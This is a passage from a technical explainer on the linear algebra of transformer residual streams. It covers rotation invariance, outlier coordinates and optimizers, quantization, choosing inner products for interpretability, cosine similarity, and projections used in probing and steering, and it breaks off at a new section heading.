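Subtracting the mean does depend on the axes. The mean of 7 and 1 is 4, so (7, 1) becomes (3, −3), and a quarter turn counterclockwise takes that to (3, 3). Turning first gives (−1, 7), whose mean is 3, and subtracting the mean then gives (−4, 4). Applying gains also depends on the axes. Gains of 2 and 1 change the normalized vector (1.4, 0.2) to (2.8, 0.2), and the same turn takes that to (−0.2, 2.8). Turning first gives (−0.2, 1.4), and applying the gains then gives (−0.4, 1.4).

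Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, got around both problems by moving these steps into the neighboring weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Fold the gains into the matrices that read next. The reading vector (1, 2) gets 3.2 from (2.8, 0.2). Without the gains, the vector (2, 2) gets the same 3.2 from (1.4, 0.2).
2. Subtract the mean from everything that layers write, instead of from the stream when they read it. If one layer writes (7, 1) and another writes (1, 3), subtracting the mean from each gives (3, −3) and (−1, 1), which add up to (2, −2). Adding first gives (8, 4), and subtracting the mean from that also gives (2, −2).
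3. Only the harmless division now stands between the layers, so rotate the stream and all the weights that touch it.

Ashkboos and colleagues proved that the rotated network gives the same outputs as the original. They used this to compress models by lining up the axes with the directions in which activations vary most, then deleting the coordinates that vary least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Meta's Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

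So once the gains and the mean subtraction have been moved into the weights, any rotation of the stream leaves the model's output unchanged, as long as the weights are rotated to match. But training produces only one of these equivalent sets of weights, and some may be more likely than others.

### Outlier coordinates

Around 2022, Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, set out to explain this because it conflicted with the 2021 argument. They wanted to know why a large vector would lie along an axis; its size alone didn't surprise them. In a stream with d coordinates and no special axes, a feature should point in a random direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate.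 Their test model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, so each coordinate should receive about 1/36 of a feature's size. Instead, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6 or below -6, the threshold Dettmers had used.

Their more general measure was *kurtosis*, which is high when a few numbers in a list are far larger than the rest. It is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. A list of 100 numbers, half of them 1 and half −1, has a kurtosis of 1. Changing one of the 1s to 10 and one of the −1s to −10 raises the kurtosis to about 22.6.

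Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space look like draws from a bell curve, and so do those of sums of such directions. A stream without special axes should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3, though a value of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are ordinary, because other kinds of features could also produce it. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the activations.

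They then tested three possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector, so that no step in the stream depended on the axes. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.
- **Rounding when the model runs.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a model might keep large and small values in separate coordinates to avoid rounding errors. But rotating the finished model changed its loss by a tiny amount, less than the variation between training runs with different random starts.
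- **Rounding during training.** They trained one model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer, and another in which every read and write had a different rotation. Both learned as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream itself.

In the model with a single shared rotation, the outliers reappeared after the rotation moved the vectors into the coordinates that the layers' weights use. With separate rotations, only small traces of the outliers remained. The outliers therefore seem to come from something that acts on weights one at a time and builds up only when the layers share a set of axes.

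### Adam and its alternatives

That left the *optimizer*, the rule that turns derivatives of the model's error into changes to its weights. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of these derivatives. The more common Adam optimizer also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent derivatives, so at the first step every weight with a nonzero derivative moves the same distance.

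Suppose the gradient is (5, 0). Ignoring signs and the overall step size, SGD moves along (5, 0) and Adam along (1, 0). Now rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (3, 4). SGD moves along (3, 4), which is (5, 0) once the rotation is undone. Adam moves along (1, 1), which is (1.4, −0.2) once the rotation is undone. Rotating the axes therefore changes the model that Adam trains but not the one that SGD trains. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2023 that Adam makes the residual stream's coordinates matter, but they did not train a model without it.

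In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum, which averages recent gradients. *Excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so they chose a small model. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers at that scale. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) adds evidence from models with 130 million parameters, where lower learning rates and a setting that weakens Adam's per-weight division both slowed the growth of kurtosis.

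SGD is too slow for large language models, but the newer Muon optimizer isn't. Muon adjusts a whole weight matrix at once. For a matrix with a single column, it scales the gradient to length 1, so the gradient (5, 0) becomes (1, 0). In rotated axes, the same gradient could be (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8). Rotating back gives (1, 0) again, so the choice of axes makes no difference. According to *MUON+* (2026), Adam and its variant AdamW remain dominant, but developers have used Muon for production models such as Kimi and GLM.

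*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Muon on models with 1.4 billion parameters. The paper is about *quantization*, which saves memory by storing each number in only a few bits. Outliers make quantization less accurate. Suppose a computer has to store the vector (20, 0.3, −0.5, 0.8) using only whole multiples of a fixed step, from −7 to 7 steps. The step must be about 2.9 to reach 20, so the other three values all round to zero. One suitable rotation turns the vector into (10.3, 9.2, 10, 10.5), and a step of 1.5 is enough. Rounding and rotating back gives (20.25, 0.75, −0.75, 0.75), which approximately preserves the small values. *QuaRot* (2024) applies such rotations to whole models.

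Park and colleagues measured the effect in *perplexity*, a score for prediction error where lower is better and 1 is perfect. Plain 4-bit rounding gave their Adam-trained model a perplexity of 14,476, and QuaRot reduced it to 16.6. So the choice of axes can greatly affect a model's predictions when its numbers are rounded, even if it makes no difference to the function the model computes without rounding.

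To prevent outliers in the first place, Park and colleagues combined Muon with a normalization that has only one gain. They kept Adam for the token embeddings, because Muon is slow there, and added a learned matrix after the embedding to spread out any outliers that formed. They compared versions trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity at full precision | Perplexity at 4 bits |
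|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| Muon throughout | 361 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

The full recipe removed the outliers without worsening the model's predictions, and they also did not appear when the researchers trained a model on a trillion tokens. Muon alone was not enough, and at this scale the embeddings and the per-coordinate gains also seem to matter, although changing the gains alone had not helped in the 2023 experiments.

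In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with as many as six optimizers, and measured how far the largest activation exceeded the median. Muon had the lowest ratio, while Shampoo, a close relative that also works on whole matrices, had the highest. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that per-weight updates are the only cause of outliers. Shampoo's models also generally held up best under 4-bit rounding, so the size of the outliers is a poor guide to how much rounding damages a model. Muon's benefit seems smaller when developers use it only to tune an existing model. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those tuned with Adam on only four of eight benchmarks.

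### What the outliers do

Some outliers, called *massive activations*, appear at a single token, usually the first. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they occur in every model examined so far. Others stay in one coordinate across nearly all tokens. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the second kind in four large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens, whatever the text.

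A value that hardly depends on the text can't carry much information about it. Qiu and colleagues argue that the model uses this value to control the scale of everything else. RMSNorm turns (3, −3, 3, 3) into (1, −1, 1, 1). If the last coordinate is 13 instead, the root mean square rises from 3 to 7, and the result is about (0.43, −0.43, 0.43, 1.86). The large coordinate has shrunk the other three by more than half. A small gain can then nearly erase the outlier. In models with such outliers, they found gains as low as 0.004 on the outlier coordinate, compared with about 1 for most others. This may partly explain why the outlier lies on an axis. A large value in a slanted direction would rescale the vector just as well, but per-coordinate gains couldn't remove it without affecting other information.

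An experiment in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) fits this account. In a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, deleting the dominant coordinate from the input to the attention layers raised perplexity from 15.7 to 449. Replacing the coordinate with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.9. The model's performance depended on the coordinate being large, but barely on how it varied from one token to the next. Someone who saw only the deletion result might conclude that the coordinate held crucial information.

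Researchers disagree about whether models need outliers. *S2D* (2026) describes their extreme size as mostly a by-product of optimization. But when Qiu and colleagues capped the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model at 100 during training, the training failed, and a cap of 1,000 slightly worsened the final loss. When they instead added a small learned gate after each normalization, which let the model rescale vectors directly, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. They still trained with Adam. Together with Park's results, this suggests that an ordinary transformer comes to depend on its outliers, but that one with another way to control scale can work without them.

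### The ordinary coordinates

Outliers occupy only a few coordinates, so they don't show whether the hundreds of others mean anything. If training set the axes at random, two models with different random starting weights would end up with unrelated axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly proposes that models with the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream, except in directions fixed by shared input and output weights.

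de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the axes are arbitrary in 12 models from six families. They ran 627 sentences through two models at a time. For each coordinate of one model, they found the coordinate of the other that correlated with it best on some of the sentences, and then measured the correlation on the rest. Next they randomly rotated one model's activations and repeated the matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The gap was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs.

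The original axes also beat random ones, on average, at matching linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, with gaps from 0.018 to 0.054. In a set of models whose training the researchers could follow, the gap was close to zero before training and grew to about 0.014 by the end, so most of the advantage comes from training, as with the outliers. The researchers suggest that Adam may cause this too, by letting some coordinates respond to the same properties as a few of the MLP neurons that write to them, but they did not test this.

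They also searched for the best possible rotation, and it matched the linguistic properties far better than the original axes did. One rotation shared across all 16 linguistic tasks worked about as well as a separate rotation for each. Even where the model's own coordinates carry some information, other directions carry it much more clearly. This supports the usual practice of looking for directions in the stream before coordinates.

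The random rotations also help check claims about single coordinates. In a stream with 768 coordinates, one is likely to correlate with almost any property by chance. A researcher who finds that coordinate 300 is high for French text can rotate the activations at random, find the new coordinate that best correlates with French, and repeat this many times. If these rotated coordinates correlate with French just as strongly on new text, the correlation gives no reason to think coordinate 300 is special.

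## Change of basis: which lengths and angles can be trusted?

The rotations that leave a transformer's output unchanged also preserve every length and angle, so a researcher who measures the angle between two directions in the residual stream gets the same answer in every rotated copy of the model. Other changes of basis can change the answer. In the last chapter of the linear algebra series, 3Blue1Brown points out that determinants and eigenvectors don't depend on the coordinate system. The lengths and angles of arrows drawn on paper don't either, but the usual formula for computing them does, which the lesson on change of basis doesn't mention.

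### Measuring with Jennifer's grid

Jennifer, the fictional friend in that lesson, uses basis vectors that the viewer would write as (2, 1) and (−1, 1). In the lesson's example, the viewer's arrow (3, 2) has coordinates (5/3, 1/3) in her system, because 5/3 × (2, 1) + 1/3 × (−1, 1) = (3, 2).

Changing the basis doesn't change a transformation's determinant. The matrix for a quarter turn counterclockwise has columns (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the viewer's coordinates, and (1/3, 5/3) and (−2/3, −1/3) in Jennifer's. The determinant of a matrix with columns (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, which is 1 in both cases. Eigenvectors also stay the same as arrows, though their coordinates change. The shear that leaves the viewer's (1, 0) in place has that same arrow as an eigenvector in Jennifer's coordinates, where it is written (1/3, −1/3).

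The coordinate formula for the dot product can give a different result after a change of basis. Jennifer writes her basis vectors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so multiplying matching coordinates and adding gives 0, and she concludes that the vectors are perpendicular. In the viewer's coordinates, the same vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and their dot product is −1. Dividing by their lengths, √5 and √2, gives a *cosine similarity* of about −0.32, or an angle of about 108 degrees. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Jennifer also gets lengths wrong. The viewer's arrow (3, 2) has a squared length of 13, but her coordinates for it, (5/3, 1/3), give 25/9 + 1/9, or about 2.9.

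She can correct her formula with the *Gram matrix*, which lists the dot products of her basis vectors with one another, as the viewer measures them:

[[5, −1], [−1, 2]]

For arrows with coordinates (a, b) and (c, d) in her system, the corrected dot product is 5ac − ad − bc + 2bd. For (5/3, 1/3) with itself, this gives (125 − 5 − 5 + 2)/9 = 13, the correct squared length.

If the columns of A are the new basis vectors, the arrows with new coordinates x and y have the dot product (Ax) · (Ay) = xᵀAᵀAy, where AᵀA is the Gram matrix. The plain formula xᵀy is right for all arrows only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, meaning that A is orthogonal. If the basis vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the plain formula still gives correct angles, and every length is off by the same factor. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), the Gram matrix is twice the identity, so the formula makes every length too short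 by a factor of √2.

Any symmetric matrix G for which xᵀGx is positive for every nonzero x defines an *inner product*, a rule that gives vectors lengths and angles. Jennifer's uncorrected formula is also an inner product. For arrows drawn on paper, anyone can check with a ruler that the viewer's inner product is the right one. Researchers have no such measurement for activations, so they need some other reason to prefer one inner product.

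### Arrows and reading vectors

Some calculations need no inner product, provided that each vector is converted correctly. Suppose a layer applies the reading vector (1, 1) to the arrow (3, 2) and gets 3 + 2 = 5. In Jennifer's system, the reading vector's entries are its values on her basis vectors, (1, 1) · (2, 1) = 3 and (1, 1) · (−1, 1) = 0, so it becomes (3, 0). The arrow becomes (5/3, 1/3), and the reading is still 3 × 5/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 5.

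If she converts (1, 1) as an arrow instead, she gets (2/3, 1/3). Its dot product with (5/3, 1/3) is 11/9, or about 1.2, which is wrong. To convert to her system, she must multiply arrows by A⁻¹ and reading vectors by Aᵀ. The two conversions agree only when A is orthogonal.

This complicates the lesson on duality. Sanderson and colleagues match each linear function from vectors to numbers with a unique vector, by writing the function as a one-row matrix and turning the row into a column. The viewer's row (1, 1) becomes the arrow (1, 1). Jennifer's row for the same function is (3, 0), which becomes three times her first basis vector, or (6, 3) in the viewer's coordinates. The two arrows point in different directions. The matching vector is unique only after someone has chosen an inner product, and the lesson uses the ordinary dot product without presenting it as a choice. Jennifer can recover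 the viewer's arrow by applying the inverse of her Gram matrix to (3, 0), which gives (2/3, 1/3), her coordinates for that arrow.

In interpretability, the weights of a probe are a reading vector, while a *steering vector*, which researchers add to an activation to change a model's behavior, is an arrow. A program stores both as lists of the same length, so it's easy to use one as the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that without an inner product, the only rule that converts probes to steering vectors consistently in every coordinate system is the one that always gives zero. For example, multiplying by a fixed nonzero matrix fails when every activation is doubled. The steering vector must then double to have the same effect, and the probe must halve to give the same readings, but the matrix converts a halved probe to a halved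 steering vector.

The mistake is common in published work. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bhalla and others that adds both probes and steering vectors to activations, and compares their directions by cosine similarity. They don't object to either step if the researcher states the inner product. They also sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them alone:

| Change of coordinates | What it preserves | What it can alter |
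|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Rank, span, whether one subspace contains another | Angles and lengths |
| A rotation or reflection, with one scaling of the whole space | All of the above, plus angles, cosine similarity and nearest neighbors | Lengths, distances and the size of a steering step |
| A rotation or reflection alone | All of the above, plus lengths and distances | Single coordinates |

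### Stretches that leave the output unchanged

The last step of a language model allows the changes in the first row of the table, not only rotations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ for the final activation and γ for a word's unembedding vector, so the word's logit is λ · γ. If we replace every γ with Aγ, where A is any invertible matrix, and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, the logit becomes λᵀA⁻¹Aγ, which equals λ · γ. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector also leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax.

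In the toy model from the first section, the final vector was (2, 1), and the unembedding rows were (1, 2) for "Paris" and (2, −1) for "Rome". If A doubles the first coordinate of each row, the rows become (2, 2) and (4, −1), and the final vector's first coordinate is halved to compensate, giving (1, 1). The logits are still 4 and 3, so "Paris" still has a probability of 73%, but the angle between the rows has changed from 90 degrees to about 59. Training scores a model only on its probabilities, so Park, Choe and Veitch see no obvious reason to expect the ordinary dot product between unembedding vectors to be meaningful.

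Some of these stretches don't require a new architecture. In a model such as Llama 2, which keeps its unembedding separate from its token embedding, doubling a gain in the last normalization and halving the matching column of the unembedding changes the angles between unembedding vectors but not the model's output. Mixing coordinates arbitrarily would require an extra matrix, so a standard transformer can't implement every A.

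Attention heads allow more freedom in the choice of basis. To score an earlier position, a head takes the dot product of a *query*, computed from the current position, with a *key*, computed from the earlier one. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give a score of 5. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key gives (2, 2) · (1.5, 1), which is also 5. In ordinary attention, multiplying every query by any invertible matrix leaves the scores unchanged, as long as every key is multiplied by that matrix's inverse transpose. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

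Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosine similarity of their keys. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. They object to explaining KeyDiff's success by angles between keys, because the attention scores don't determine those angles, but they don't dispute that the method works in practice. The same change to queries and keys has no effect on the residual stream, so angles measured there are more trustworthy than angles measured inside a head.

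### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch propose choosing an inner product based on the meanings of words. They define a concept as anything that can vary on its own, such as whether a word is male or female. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can change freely without the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female with English or French. Changing English to French is not separable from changing English to Russian. A *causal inner product* is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular.

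Suppose that "king" has the unembedding vector (1, 0), "queen" (3, 1), "roi" (0, 1) and "reine" (2, 2). Changing male to female adds (2, 1) in either language, and changing English to French adds (−1, 1) for either gender. These two differences are Jennifer's basis vectors in 3Blue1Brown's change of basis video. The angle between them is 108 degrees under the ordinary dot product, but the causal inner product has to make them perpendicular.

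Real models have too many concepts for anyone to list them and look for a suitable grid. Park, Choe and Veitch instead derive one from the *covariance matrix* of the unembedding vectors, C, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. The argument has four steps:

1. Write the inner product of u and v as uᵀMv, and let γ_W and γ_Z be the directions of two separable concepts among the unembedding vectors. They are perpendicular if γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0.
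2. Pick a word at random from the vocabulary and score it on each concept by taking its dot products with Mγ_W and Mγ_Z. Assume that the scores are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.
3. The covariance of the two scores is (Mγ_W)ᵀC(Mγ_Z), so this must be zero.
4. If M = C⁻¹, the expression in step 3 becomes γ_WᵀC⁻¹γ_Z, and setting it to zero is the same condition as in step 1.

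Park, Choe and Veitch prove that if a causal inner product exists and there are enough mutually separable concepts to form a basis, C⁻¹ makes all their directions perpendicular. The assumptions don't determine how long each direction should be relative to the others, and they chose C⁻¹ because it is simple.

For the four words above, C is [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5]], and C⁻¹ is 4/9 times [[2, −1], [−1, 5]]. Multiplying C⁻¹ by the French direction (−1, 1) gives 4/9 × (−3, 6). The dot product of this result with the female direction (2, 1) is 4/9 × (−6 + 6) = 0, so the French and female directions are now perpendicular.

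The same matrix converts a probe into a steering vector. The direction (2, 1) is a probe for gender, since its dot product with the final activation is the logit of "queen" minus that of "king". Multiplying it by C⁻¹ gives (4/3, 4/3). Adding this vector to the activation raises the logit of "queen" by 4 relative to "king" and does not change "roi" relative to "king". Adding the probe itself raises "queen" by 5 relative to "king" but lowers "roi" by 1, which has the unintended effect of making the model less likely to use French.

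### Tests on Llama 2 and Gemma

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates. Twenty-two were mostly grammatical contrasts, such as "accept" and "accepts", but included others, such as a country and its capital. Four were changes between two languages, and one was the contrast between common and rare synonyms. Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs. They computed a concept's direction by averaging the differences within all its pairs but one, then checked whether the difference within the remaining pair pointed the same way. It generally did, far more than the differences within random pairs of words. The exception was the contrast between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

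With C⁻¹ as the inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Related concepts, such as the ten verb contrasts, formed visible groups. The researchers then added the steering vector for female to the final activation after prompts such as "Long live the", where the model had predicted "king". The logit of "queen" rose relative to "king", while that of capitalized "King" barely changed. At the highest strength, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman".

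The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding a vector to the final activation changes the difference between two logits by exactly that vector's dot product with the difference between the two unembedding vectors, so the experiment mostly repeats the finding that the concepts are perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such findings of perpendicularity are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64, so a chart of values near zero doesn't show that training made the concepts perpendicular.

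Golechha and colleagues' main target was a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. They applied the same rescaling by the covariance to random, untrained unembeddings and found the same geometry as in trained ones. This objection does not apply to the leave-one-out test from 2023, because in random unembeddings the difference between "man" and "woman" would be unrelated to the difference between "king" and "queen". The evidence that concepts have shared directions is therefore better than the evidence that this inner product is the right way to measure angles between them.

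### The dispute over cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is also widely used outside interpretability, for example to find similar products or documents. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommender models that give each user and each item a vector and predict interest from the dot product. One standard training objective penalizes only the product of the user and item matrices. Stretching a coordinate for the items and shrinking it by the same factor for the users then changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, as in the "Paris" and "Rome" example. It does change the cosine similarities between items, which are therefore arbitrary. In one special case, a permitted stretch makes every pair of different items perpendicular, so that each item is similar only to itself.

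Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Different reasonable choices of stretch gave very different similarities between items. A second common objective penalizes the user and item matrices separately, which makes the cosines unique, but the paper leaves open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, though their proofs cover only linear models.

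Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective is at fault. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching a coordinate is generally not allowed, because it would change those lengths. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions. Bouhsine concedes that Steck's warning holds for models trained on plain dot products. Language models usually compute their logits with plain dot products, so the defense applies better to image and text encoders such as CLIP, which normalize during training, than to unembeddings.

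Bouhsine's proof also has a gap, because stretching the coordinates can change the angle between vectors while keeping their lengths at 1. For example, the item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but are 60 degrees apart. With many items pointing in varied directions, no such stretch keeps all the lengths at 1, so the proof's conclusion should hold for most real data.

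Even when the basis is fixed, cosine similarity can be a poor guide to meaning. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared the vectors of BERT, an older language model, with human judgments. Cosine similarity understated how similar frequent words were to other words, and even to themselves in other sentences, after they accounted for words with several meanings. They suspect this happens because frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions of the space.

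### When the plain dot product is good enough

If the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, C and C⁻¹ are both multiples of the identity matrix, and the causal inner product gives the same angles as the ordinary one. Llama 2 seems close enough to this for many purposes. Park, Choe and Veitch were surprised to find that most separable concepts in the model were already nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. The causal inner product still did better. The ordinary product gave the contrast between common and rare words a high similarity with many unrelated concepts, and it did not show the relation between the English-to-French direction and other language directions.

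In Google's Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product failed to capture the meanings, while C⁻¹ still worked. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to embed and unembed tokens. They compared the two inner products by looking at charts, without a statistical test. For text encoders, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable. The check concerns *anisotropy*, the tendency of vectors to spread much more in some directions than in others.

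Other papers have adopted the causal inner product, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), but it did not help in one large test. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. The simplest method finds the rotation that best lines up the two languages' vectors. They compared it with a version that first rescales each space by its covariance, and with a control that stretches each space by the same amounts but in random directions. The real covariance beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the random one in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95).

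This counts against the idea that the directions in C have a special meaning that all languages share. It's weaker evidence against the 2023 theory, which treats arrows and reading vectors differently. Under that theory, you multiply unembedding vectors by the inverse square root of C and activations by the square root, so that the ordinary dot product gives the right angles. Acharya and colleagues multiply their concept vectors by the inverse square root, but their main method computes these vectors as differences between activations. If they used those vectors in this test, they should have multiplied by the square root instead.

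Another of their findings fits the theory better. They ranked directions by how much the unembedding vectors vary along them, from most to least, and measured how far down the list they had to go to account for half of a vector's squared length. For differences between activations, they had to include the directions that hold 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for random vectors. Differences between unembedding vectors leaned toward high-variance directions. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks high-variance components and enlarges low-variance ones, so a steering vector should lean toward low variance compared with its unembedding counterpart. But trained probes also leaned toward low variance, and under the theory, an ideal probe should lean the same way as the unembedding vectors.

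In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), some of whom had earlier proposed the causal inner product, call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch". Their method, *dual steering*, also converts the probe with an inverse covariance, but it weights each word by its current probability and recomputes the matrix after every small step, instead of using one matrix for all contexts. If the model puts all its probability on "king" and "queen", for instance, the covariance describes only the direction of the difference between those two words. It then has no inverse, so the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

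One experiment compared dual steering with adding the probe directly, using the final activations of Gemma 3 4B. In one sentence, the model was about to predict a verb such as "maintain", and the goal was to make it predict "maintains" instead. Adding the probe directly raised the probability of the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability straight from "maintain" to "maintains". Across the concepts tested, both methods reached the target, but dual steering changed the probabilities of other words less.

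Plain addition also worked well in some cases, typically when the total probability of the words in the concept's pairs stayed roughly constant during steering. This can happen if nearly all the probability is on those words from the start. The total also often stayed steady when Park, Nief and colleagues used the average difference between activations as the direction. That difference is already an arrow, so it can be added without conversion, but adding it could still change the ranking of unrelated words. Their experiments cover only the last step of the model, whereas researchers usually steer at earlier layers, where the right inner product is unknown.

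A practical objection to this caution is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in it are real even if other weights would compute the same function with different angles. Yao and colleagues accept this. A cosine similarity of 0.4 between two keys is a fact about one trained model. A researcher would have to retrain the model from other random starting weights and get a similar number before treating the similarity as a fact about how models represent those tokens.

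## Projection: reading, removing and adding a feature

In the lesson on dot products, Sanderson and colleagues place a copy of the number line diagonally across the plane, with 0 at the origin and 1 at the tip of a unit vector u. Projecting any vector x perpendicularly onto this line gives the number u · x. Symmetry explains why multiplying coordinates gives the same number. Because (1, 0) and u both have length 1, the projection of (1, 0) onto the diagonal line is as long as the projection of u onto the horizontal axis, which is u's first coordinate. By the same argument, (0, 1) projects to u's second coordinate. Projection is linear, so these two results determine the number for every other vector.

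Interpretability researchers use this picture for three operations on an activation x. To read a feature, they compute u · x and compare it with a threshold, which is all a linear probe does. To remove the feature, they subtract the projection of x onto u, which leaves x − (u · x)u. To steer toward the feature, they add cu to x, where c sets the strength.

In the first section's example, the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "formal" is (0.8, −0.6). The activation (2, 1) holds French at strength 2 and formality at strength 1. The reading for French is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing French subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is formality at strength 1. Steering with c = 3 adds (1.8, 2.4) to the original activation and gives (3.8, 3.4), which holds French at strength 5 and formality still at strength 1. The same vector works for reading, removing and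 adding French here because the two directions are perpendicular.

### Features that overlap

Suppose one feature has the direction f1 = (1, 0) and another has the direction f2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. An activation that contains only f2 has a dot product of 0.6 with f1, so a probe that uses f1 would detect a feature that isn't there. The reading vector r = (1, −0.75) avoids this because it is perpendicular to f2, which means it can't point in the same direction as f1. Its dot product with f1 is 1, and with f2 it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But r has length 1.25, so random noise in the reading is 25% larger than it would be with f1.

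Removal has a similar problem. The formula x − (u · x)u is an *orthogonal projection*, which moves each vector to the nearest point on the line (or, in more dimensions, the subspace) perpendicular to u. Removing f1 turns f2 into (0, 0.8). The reading along f1 is now 0, but f2 has lost a fifth of its length. The result equals f2 − 0.6 × f1, so the projection has canceled the false reading of f1 by adding a negative amount of f1, and reading the result with r gives −0.6.

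An *oblique projection* moves each vector at a slant instead. It measures f1 with r but subtracts along f1, giving x − (r · x)f1, which sends f1 to zero and leaves f2 unchanged. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that if two directions have cosine similarity ρ, any linear map that deletes one and preserves the other must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.6 the factor is 1.25, and for 0.99 it is about 7. If the directions are exactly opposite, no linear map can delete one and preserve the other. In 30 small networks with such an opposite pair, removing one feature more than doubled the error on the other.

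For steering, f1 is the right vector to add. Adding r = (1, −0.75), which is about 1.56 × f1 − 0.94 × f2, would suppress f2 as well as add f1. Using r here confuses arrows with reading vectors, as described in the previous section, and this mistake can occur even without a change of basis.

### Finding a direction from examples

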